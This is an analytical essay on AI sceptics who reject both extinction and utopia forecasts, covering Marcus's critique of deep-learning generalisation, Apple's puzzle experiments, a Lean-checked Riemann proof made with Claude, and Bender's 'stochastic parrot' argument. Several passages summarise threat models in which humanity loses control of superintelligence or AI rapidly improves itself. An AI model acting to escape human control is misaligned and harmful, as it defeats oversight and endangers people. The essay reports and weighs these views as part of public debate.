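# The AI hype sceptics: the case against both AI doom and AGI utopia

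## Who the hype sceptics are and what they share

AI hype sceptics are writers and researchers who reject both the prediction that artificial intelligence may soon destroy humanity and the prediction that it will soon bring abundance. Both predictions use terms with no settled definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. The label "hype sceptic" comes from outsiders, and some of the people it covers reject it.

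The dispute is mostly about large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to predict text and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build LLMs with deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

The sceptics have two sets of opponents, safety advocates and accelerationists. Safety advocates, whom critics call doomers, think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly extinction, and want action to prevent it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. Accelerationists want people to develop and adopt AI as fast as possible. Critics call them boosters, a broader term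 that also covers anyone selling AI. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* dates their online movement, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, to late 2022. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later popularised a milder version. Accelerationists argue that safety rules entrench the biggest companies, and that every delay causes deaths that better technology would have prevented.

The two camps are more closely related than they look. Justen traces much of the early talk of AGI to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s. One prominent member was the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1998 wanted to reach the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence transforms the human condition, as fast as possible. He is now the best-known advocate of stopping AI development. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, likened the quarrel between the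 camps to a religious schism. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) described their shared belief: AI is "unimaginably gigantically powerful", whether it destroys us or saves us. *Behind the Curtain* called this probably true, but also reported a complaint from Axios' technology editor, Scott Rosenberg, that the belief is self-serving because it puts the believers' work at the centre of the universe.

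The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the belief into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that this loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human. The third is that those systems will then rapidly transform the world, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. A hype sceptic doubts at least one of these claims.

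### How others have mapped the camp

Most published accounts of the debate come from people who take a side in it, and they differ on who counts as a sceptic. In June 2023, Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* described at least three extremes: people trying to prevent doomsday, Andreessen, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, whose stance was "firmly negative".

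Later that year, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, gave a fuller account of the debate in the New York Times. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* sorts people into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers include Hinton and Bengio. The warriors, who include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, talk about competition and national security. The reformers, with whom Schneier and Sanders say they agree, worry about harms already under way, such as racist policing and badly paid data work. This group includes Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed after a dispute over the risks of large language models.

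None of the three factions consists of sceptics. The reformers come nearest, but they are united by a view about where attention should go, which someone could hold while expecting superintelligence next year. The doubt about danger appears elsewhere in the essay, where the roboticist Rodney Brooks says that people will see existential risks coming and have time to change course.

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, divided AI's critics by their view of its capability in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. After attending a conference in Berkeley, Newton contrasted external critics, who post about AI online, with internal critics, who build or study it. In Newton's summary, the external critics hold that AI "is fake and sucks", while the internal critics, with whom Newton sides, hold that it is real and dangerous. The only prominent person Newton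 linked to the external critics was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who, according to Newton, doesn't quite say that AI is fake but gives academic credentials to people who do.

As evidence that AI is real, Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users at the time, the quarter-trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the following year, and uses ranging from detecting tuberculosis to restoring a patient's lost voice. This is good evidence against the claim that AI is "fake", but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, and Newton conceded that nobody knew whether LLMs would reach it.

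Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and calls himself a sceptic, replied a week later in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. He sorted the sceptics into eight groups and gave Marcus, who fitted several of them, a separate entry. For each group, Riley asked whether its members think AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven groups and "kind of" for the "neo-Luddite wing", which includes the journalists Ed Zitron and Brian Merchant. When Riley pressed Newton for sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named Zitron and the website Pivot to AI, whose writers Riley puts in the same wing.

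Riley's list also shows how little the other groups have in common. The cognitive scientists, such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, think that feeding LLMs more data and computing power will not produce AGI, though many of them believe other methods could. Riley places the linguist Emily Bender with Gebru among scholars who see AI as powerful and the power of the companies behind it as a danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor form the "Princeton School", which likes AI and thinks fears of extinction are excessive. Riley is a friend of Marcus and offers the list as a personal impression. Riley also slightly misdescribes Newton's two camps as a division of AI sceptics, when Newton was dividing AI's critics. But Riley has the stronger case on the main point, because Newton treated the harshest group as representative of the whole.

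Others whom Newton criticised also objected. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, complained that Newton never engaged deeply with the arguments about what LLMs cannot do. David Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, proposed a different slogan: AI is real, but the hype is manufactured.

A few months before that exchange, the political writer Matthew Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, had proposed a way of dividing the debate that fits the hype sceptics better. Yglesias calls the camp "normalizers": people who hold the same sorts of opinions about AI that they hold about crypto, mobile phones or social media. Some expect a bubble to burst, others worry about algorithmic bias or monopoly, and others hope to get rich from start-ups. They share a disbelief in superintelligence. On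 this view, many supposed AI optimists are hopeful about AI but sceptical of superintelligence. Yglesias has more sympathy for the safety advocates, and argues that "doomer" misdescribes most of them, since nobody calls people who want rules for power stations electricity doomers.

The broadest grouping comes from Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, who work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. Their 2026 conference paper, *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, divides experts by the outcome they expect. Under the "dominance doctrine", whoever first builds superintelligence can overpower everyone else. Under the "extinction doctrine", humanity loses control of it. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over many or most human tasks but leaves states, markets and the human species in place. The paper cites Marcus,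 Chollet and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun for the replacement doctrine's doubts about current methods. But it also places Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under this doctrine, based on essays about a prosperous automated future. Amodei also appears in the paper's list of extinction estimates, at 10 to 25 per cent. The paper acknowledges that its boundaries are porous, and the replacement doctrine is too broad to identify the sceptics because it includes both people who think LLMs are a dead end and people who expect them to do nearly everyone's job.

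The Atlantic has tended to describe two sides and then find critics of both. The notes to its February 2026 podcast *What Do the People Building AI Believe?* name doomers and accelerationists as the major factions shaping the industry. They mention no sceptical faction, which fits Newton's observation that the doubters are mostly outside the companies. The magazine's September 2025 books newsletter, *Publishing's New Microgenre*, described the same two groups and added that Adam Becker, a journalist and former astrophysicist, "disagrees with both groups". Becker had just reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for the magazine. He argues that both sides inflate distant possibilities and overlook the immediate dangers of careless deployment. Karpf, who discussed the book with Becker in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, thought its basic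 fault was that it never properly defines intelligence.

Outsiders still use less flattering labels for the sceptics. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) divides the public into power users, doubters and resisters, and describes the doubters as people who still picture AI as glitchy chatbots and "aren't using its full capabilities". This is a poor description of Riley's cognitive scientists, who study these systems for a living, though it may well be true of someone who tried a free chatbot once.

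### The shared inference

The sceptics vary widely but share an argument. Extinction and abundance both require immensely powerful AI that arrives soon and affects the world quickly. They argue that AI is weaker than that, or its effects are slower, so both forecasts fail.

Newton wrote out a version of the sceptics' argument on their behalf. In his version, LLMs predict text and do not understand concepts as people do, so they cannot become superintelligent. Larger models and more data have begun to bring diminishing returns. These limits are permanent. The industry will therefore probably never earn back its investment, and superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever.

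A model's failures, or a slowdown in its improvement, are evidence about one method at one date, and a better model can overturn them. Showing that AI's limits are permanent would take an argument that no method could succeed, and most sceptics don't make one. Marcus told Newton that powerful AI will arrive, but that generative AI is extremely unlikely to deliver it. If Marcus is right, the question of whether people can control such a system will come back later, about a different machine. The delay wouldn't make that machine safe, though it would give people time they could use to prepare.

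In a recent piece, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to several Anthropic employees who had said online that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport answered that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. If he is right, that rules out the employees' forecast but doesn't settle what some other laboratory might build in 2045.

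Safety advocates also reason this way. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, acknowledged that the disappointment seemed to threaten the foundations of the doomers' case, but reported that they felt undeterred.

On Williams's distinction, each of the claims about superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Most sceptical evidence bears on speed and scale, so it can greatly weaken a forecast for 2028 without affecting the claim about direction. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of AGI within five years from 50 per cent to 10 no longer has a case for betting a company on it, but still has one for paying for safety research, because a one-in-ten chance of meeting such systems unprepared is still large.

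The inference is also weaker against doom than against utopia. Abundance requires AI to spread through hospitals, factories and offices, so slow adoption counts heavily against it. A catastrophe might need only one system, or one group misusing it. Lesser harms don't require AGI. Newton cited Amazon's security chief, who in 2024 saw attempted attacks rise from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months. That figure covers only attempts and doesn't show how many of them AI caused, but doubts about superintelligence do nothing to reduce this sort of danger.

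The sceptics' opponents have a similar gap in their argument. Rapid progress would refute the claim that AI is weak, but it would not establish either forecast. Extinction also requires that people fail to control the systems, and abundance requires that they succeed and then share the proceeds. Amadori and colleagues distinguish their dominance and extinction doctrines on this point, since adherents of both expect superintelligence soon but disagree about whether anyone can keep control of it.

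This is why some critics of doom argue about control and motive as well as capability. The dispute continued in October 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called the psychologist's public writing on AI dishonourable. The following month, Pinker (2026) discussed rationality, altruism and the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

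### Three positions and a loose grouping

The sceptical case rests mostly on three arguments. Marcus argues that deep learning does not generalise reliably to cases unlike its training examples, so LLMs alone will not produce AGI. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the term "AI" is a sales pitch, and that doom and boosterism are two forms of the same hype. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is an important technology that will spread slowly, as electricity did. Narayanan rejects the label "sceptic".

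These people have no joint organisation, membership or programme. Justen, who works at a journalism centre with funding from Coefficient Giving, the safety movement's largest donor, counts a group as a "tribe" only if it has shared infrastructure, such as annual events, funders or forums. The safety advocates easily qualify, because Coefficient Giving has directed more than $530 million towards reducing risks from advanced AI. People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view do not qualify, because nobody holds conferences, lobbies or spends millions to promote it. The AI ethics scholars around Gebru have conferences and institutes, but they organise around bias and corporate power, not Marcus's technical argument.

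Sceptics outside these three positions share the doubts. In May 2026 Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi published *AI as Social Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They reject both endings of the Singularity story, in which machines casually eliminate humanity or humans become like gods. They cite Becker on the story's hold on the industry. Farrell had reviewed Becker's book *More Everything Forever* in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). Farrell and Shalizi compare LLMs to markets and bureaucracies, which also systematically reorganise relations among people. On this account, someone who questions a chatbot is dealing at a distance with the people who wrote its training text, under the illusion of dealing only with a machine.

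Farrell and Shalizi allow that AI may turn out to be very important, and they complain that tales of omnipotent AGI are "not nearly weird enough". They call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This is harder to accept as reassurance because they compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which have no minds but which people have often failed to control. Schneier and Sanders had earlier quoted Farrell and Shalizi describing monopolistic platforms as "shoggoths", the monstrous servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebelled against their makers.

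## Gary Marcus's argument that deep learning does not generalise reliably

Marcus first developed his argument long before LLMs existed, in response to a theory of the human mind. In the 1980s and 1990s some psychologists built small neural networks that learned things like the past tenses of English verbs, and proposed that the mind, like these networks, works without rules. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) objected that people can apply a rule to words they have never heard before, and that these networks can't. Someone who hears that "blicket" is a verb knows that "blicketing" is a form of it. The rule "add -ing to the stem" contains a variable, a blank that any verb can fill, even a new one. Computer scientists call the use of such rules symbol manipulation, and Marcus thought the mind must do it too.

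### Why the network answers 1110

Marcus's simplest example is copying. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), lists four training examples, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each with itself as the right answer. Nearly everyone who is then asked for the answer for 1111 says 1111. But the examples all end in 0, which makes them even as binary numbers, while 1111 is odd. The rule "copy the first three digits, then write 0" therefore fits the examples equally well, and it gives 1110 as the answer for 1111.

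A simple network trained to copy even binary numbers, which all end in 0, generally outputs 1110 when given 1111. Marcus tested this on a larger network with ten input units and ten output units, one for each digit, and ten "hidden" units in between. After training on all 1,024 possible strings, the network copied them correctly. After training on only the even numbers, it output nine 1s and a 0 when given a string of ten 1s. It still failed when Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples.

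The cause lies in back-propagation, the procedure that trains these networks and also today's LLMs. After each example it adjusts the weight, or strength, of every connection. For a connection from a hidden unit to an output unit, the formula is:

change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × activity of the hidden unit

The formula refers only to this output unit and the unit that feeds it. For the last digit, the target is 0 in every example, so "target − output" is always negative and each adjustment pushes the output closer to 0. The other nine output units learn to copy, but their targets don't appear in the formula, so nothing they learn carries over to the tenth. On the input side, each adjustment is multiplied by the input unit's activity, which is always 0 for the last digit, so those weights keep their random starting values. Marcus calls this "training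 independence".

Marcus argued that more examples of the same kind don't help a network generalise: it could learn sentences like "a rose is a rose" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. He also taught one network to copy all ten digits, then to reverse strings using only even numbers. It could not reverse strings of odd numbers, even though it had already learned to copy those digits.

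Marcus considered 1110 a reasonable answer, since no number in the training data ended in 1, but it is not the answer people give. Even infants seem to generalise more freely than the network. In an experiment by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga", and afterwards responded differently to new syllables that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe".

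The formal result is narrower than the argument based on it. It covers only items outside what Marcus calls the training space, meaning items with a feature that never appeared in training, such as a 1 in the last place of a binary number. Marcus left open how well networks generalise inside that space. He also did not claim that no network could copy odd numbers, and a network that represents the whole number with a single unit can do so easily.

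Marcus's formal result from 1998 mostly does not apply to LLMs. An LLM breaks an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into familiar fragments, and its design lets it copy fragments from earlier in a text, so it can easily finish the sentence "a blicket is a". By Marcus's own definition, most of what people type into a chatbot probably lies inside the training space. The case that LLMs generalise unreliably therefore has to rest on how they behave.

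### From "approaching a wall" to the neurosymbolic remedy

Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) broadened the argument into ten concerns about the whole field. Its central claim was that deep learning interpolates well between examples it has seen but often fails to extrapolate beyond them. Researchers now call such extrapolation out-of-distribution generalisation. As evidence, Marcus cited a test by researchers at the company Vicarious. DeepMind's systems had learned to play the video game Breakout very well, but one failed when the researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height. In another test, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages that models had to answer questions about, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

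Marcus also complained that deep learning could not learn a concept from a definition. If someone explains that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21, you know immediately whether you have one. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", though he wanted to supplement it with other methods rather than replace it.

By 2022 Marcus also had to answer the case for scaling. Researchers at OpenAI had found that language models improve in a regular way as they grow and learn from more data. His Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) argued that predicting the next word is a poor measure of comprehension, and that the trend was an observation that might stop holding, perhaps soon. It gave an example in which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of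 grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

Altman argued for pressing ahead. His essay *Moore's Law for Everything* forecast that computers would think, read legal documents and give medical advice within years. Marcus later recalled that Altman had ridiculed him for saying that scaling would not lead to AGI. GPT-4 supported Altman's side better than ridicule did, as it appeared about a year after the "wall" essay and was a large improvement on GPT-3.

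Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI. That claim is easier to defend than a forecast of an imminent slowdown, and companies no longer rely on scale alone but also train models by trial and error to reason at length before answering. But the essay did suggest that deep learning might already be reaching diminishing returns, and it was wrong about that.

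Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or code. He compares it to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of the mind, with LLMs resembling the fast, automatic system and classical AI the slow, deliberate one. In Nautilus, he offered the dungeon game NetHack as evidence that rules still matter. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so a player can't memorise the map, and in a 2021 competition a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry three to one. Marcus claims only that a hybrid would get us part of the way to AGI.

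### Apple's puzzle experiments

The most widely discussed evidence for Marcus's argument came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used puzzles because a researcher can make a puzzle harder one step at a time without changing its rules.

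The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each level of difficulty, and a simulator checked every move.

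On easy puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and on harder puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote out less of their working, although they could have written much more.

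When the researchers put the solution procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. This is the result closest to Marcus's copying network. A system that really had the rule would apply it to eight disks as reliably as to five. But a person working through the 255 moves for eight disks by hand would probably slip too, so the failure doesn't show that the models had no grasp of the rule.

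Lawsen (2025) published a quick rebuttal to the study, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen noticed that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the study had penalised models for not solving unsolvable puzzles. He also argued that the models cut long answers short to save space. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did so with very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

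Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and defended the rest. They replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before the model ran out of space. Lawsen's own calculation supports them, because it puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. A model that stops early to save space also wouldn't make an illegal move first. Shojaee and colleagues compared letting a model answer with a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

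In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a Spanish team (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but Gemini still failed at about eight disks. On river puzzles that had a solution, it managed 100 pairs with a boat for four. It also easily solved the small puzzles with a boat for two, including the three-pair version that the models Apple tested had failed. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

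The Tower of Hanoi result holds up, but most of the river-crossing result does not. Lawsen's program matters more for forecasting, because it shows that a model that can't reliably carry out 255 moves can write code that does, and a user who wants the puzzle solved will run the code. Marcus could fairly call this combination of model and code neurosymbolic, but then the weakness of the network by itself is poor evidence of what an AI product can do.

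### Marcus's predictions

Marcus has clearly been right on some points. In 2001 he conjectured that the recurrent networks of the day would struggle to extend grammatical structure to unfamiliar sentences. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested more advanced versions and found that they "fail spectacularly" when a task requires them to systematically recombine what they have learned. Marcus was also right to doubt Hinton's 2016 claim that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2022, Nautilus noted, AI had not replaced any radiologists.

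Marcus's forecasts that deep learning would hit a wall have done much worse. He made the first nearly five years before ChatGPT and repeated it a year before GPT-4. The schmister problem was a fair criticism in 2018, but any current chatbot can solve it. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus stood by the 2022 essay and wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. Some still hold, since models still make confident errors, but restating the concerns without a date leaves out the part of the forecast that other people could check.

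Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that in September 2024 Marcus criticised an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus was clearly wrong, but so were forecasters on Metaculus, whose central estimate was still 2035 only days before the proof appeared. Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and that prediction looks right so far.

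### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

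Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it doesn't mean AGI has arrived. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which holds over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus likened the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was won by brute force and led to little outside chess.

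Alpöge's own account gives Claude more credit. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes choosing the line of attack and finding the right setting for it, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge says one of Claude's suggestions, about the length of a chain of constructions in the argument, was enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. This fits badly with Marcus's picture of a brilliant mathematician driving the process, and with Marcus's remark that he had heard of no new techniques.

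Marcus argued that if AGI had arrived, the Riemann proof wouldn't have needed a human guide. In October OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. These results don't establish AGI, but they show that how much human guidance AI needs already depends on the problem.

Marcus's complaint about elegance may become outdated. He had cited Alpöge's statement that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but in the same announcement Alpöge predicted that the argument would soon become far simpler. That was only an intuition, and even a short Lean proof can be hard for people to understand, so mathematicians still have to work out what they can learn from the argument.

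The dependence on Lean is a better point, and it partly supports Marcus. A neural network that proposes arguments, combined with a symbolic system that rejects the bad ones, is a neurosymbolic system, which is more or less what he had been recommending. But if symbolic software was the missing ingredient, the leading companies already have it, and his argument gives much less reason to expect a long wait for powerful AI.

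The proof also casts doubt on the claim that deep learning only interpolates. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude had no proof to imitate. The argument does draw on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, but if recombining known mathematics counts as interpolation, then so does most of what human mathematicians do. The proof doesn't refute Marcus's claim about reliability, because a system can produce many wrong steps and still find a proof if something else catches the errors.

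### Does the result transfer?

Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact about checking. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he argued that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. That uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is. Mowshowitz likewise told readers to update their expectations.

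Häggström, a mathematician who fears extinction from AI, makes a similar case. He argues that mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research, and that AI has advanced quickly in programming too. Some people suggested that the Riemann hypothesis had simply turned out to be easier than expected. Häggström reports that Nate Soares replied that finding far more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier than expected.

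Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree more about which fields resemble mathematics than about the proof. Marcus gives medicine, biology, business and robotics as examples of fields where the methods won't help much. His post doesn't discuss AI research, the field that matters most to Yudkowsky. A researcher can often measure whether a new training method works better than an old one, so AI research is easier to check than business strategy, though still harder to check than a proof. Lean can check a proof definitively, while an experiment on a large model takes money and time, and a higher benchmark score may not mean a better model. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to expect faster AI research, but it doesn't establish how much faster.

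### What Marcus thinks about risk

Marcus is worried about AI despite his doubts about LLMs. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that May he urged the US Senate to regulate AI, though he doubts that AI will cause human extinction.

These views are consistent because the danger Marcus stresses comes from unreliable systems that people trust too much. His 2022 essay described a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the road, so the driver had to take over. A sceptic can support strict rules against such harm without believing any forecast of AGI.

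The Riemann result challenges Marcus's doubt that AI will cause human extinction more than it challenges his support for regulation. His technical argument is reassuring mainly because it suggests that very capable AI is far away. If capabilities keep arriving sooner than he expects while reliability lags behind, the case for regulation gets stronger, and his doubt about extinction would need a different argument to support it.

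## Bender and Hanna's argument that "AI" is a sales pitch

Marcus wants companies to build a better kind of AI, whereas Bender and Hanna would prefer that people stopped calling anything "AI". Their case combines two arguments, and a reader can accept either one and reject the other. The argument about language, which Bender worked out with other colleagues, is that a system trained only on text doesn't understand it. The argument about power, which she and Hanna make together, is that "AI" is a label for selling automation, and that fear of AI helps the sellers as much as hope does.

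### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, responded to claims that language models "understand" language. The paper defines form as whatever an observer can record, such as sounds, marks on a page or bytes. It defines meaning as the relation between expressions and something outside language, the communicative intents that speakers might use them to convey. Understanding a sentence means getting from the expression to the intent. A language model learns by predicting text, so its training supplies many expressions but no intents. Bender and Koller concluded that the model has no way to learn the relation between them.

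In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns. It learns to predict how B will reply to A, and it notices which words turn up in similar places. One day, feeling lonely, it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

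At first A notices nothing, because small talk follows familiar patterns. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it can still send the sort of praise that B usually sends. A may be satisfied, because A is the one reading meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. The octopus can't help, because no stock phrase answers that request.

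The story contains a claim about meaning and a prediction about performance. The claim is that the octopus doesn't know what "bear" refers to, because a learner that receives only form learns only patterns in form. Bender (2026) still teaches this in her lectures. The prediction is that such a learner will fail when someone needs help with something new, and that prediction has done badly. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that, according to the 2020 paper, completing the sentence "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, which learned from text alone, could add two-digit numbers that same year.

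Today's chatbots have several advantages over the octopus. Many learn from images as well as text, and companies train them further on people's ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. Even a model that learns only from text has far more to learn from than the octopus, which overheard two people chatting. The model's training text includes a large share of what people have written about bears, sticks and weapons, so few emergencies are entirely new to it.

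### The stochastic parrot

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned about the race to build ever larger language models. Most of the paper concerned the energy and money the models require and their training on text that nobody has checked. It recommended considering the energy and money first and documenting datasets carefully. But readers remember its description of a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities (hence "stochastic", or governed by chance) and without any reference to meaning.

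In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post from May, Bender (2026) complains that the phrase has spread beyond the paper. She denies ever saying that AI is a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a description of any technology. She also objects to reports that she called a model "just" a parrot, since "just" implies a scale on which the model ranks low. The phrase was meant to make vivid what a language model does when people use it to produce text. The following month she gave IEEE Spectrum an interview about the phrase, which Bender's *Media* lists under the headline "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'".

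This defence is more cautious than some of Bender's other statements. At a lecture in November 2024, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. As a claim about performance, this is wrong, because LLMs beat guessing on everything from school arithmetic to research mathematics. She may have meant only that nothing in the process is designed to produce true statements. That was a fair description of models trained only to predict text, but it is less fair now that companies also reward models for correct answers.

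Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the parrots paper, takes a different view. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" to language models but not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them. She uses it to warn that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so wrongly conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. This is a real mistake, but exposing it doesn't settle whether a given model is intelligent on other grounds.

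The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) draws heavily on Mitchell's post in a line-by-line reading of the original passage. He takes the passage to describe what a model's text is grounded in, which is narrower than what a whole product can do. A chatbot connected to a live timetable can tell you whether a train has left. Salvaggio thinks this makes it more useful without changing much about meaning, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. He has most trouble with the paper's statement that the text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, since an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

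*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* lists at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". One is that an LLM only strings words together by how often they have followed each other, which research on models' internal workings has refuted. Another is that its apparent reasoning will collapse on unfamiliar problems, which looks weaker with each generation of models. A third is that using language means being answerable to other people for what you say. Better engineering can't refute this claim, because society decides who counts as answerable. The essay's criticism is that people who lose the argument on one claim can move to another without admitting it. The essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety advocates write, but the criticism is fair, because saying that a model picks words by chance is very different from saying that it isn't accountable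 for them.

### Does understanding limit what a system can do?

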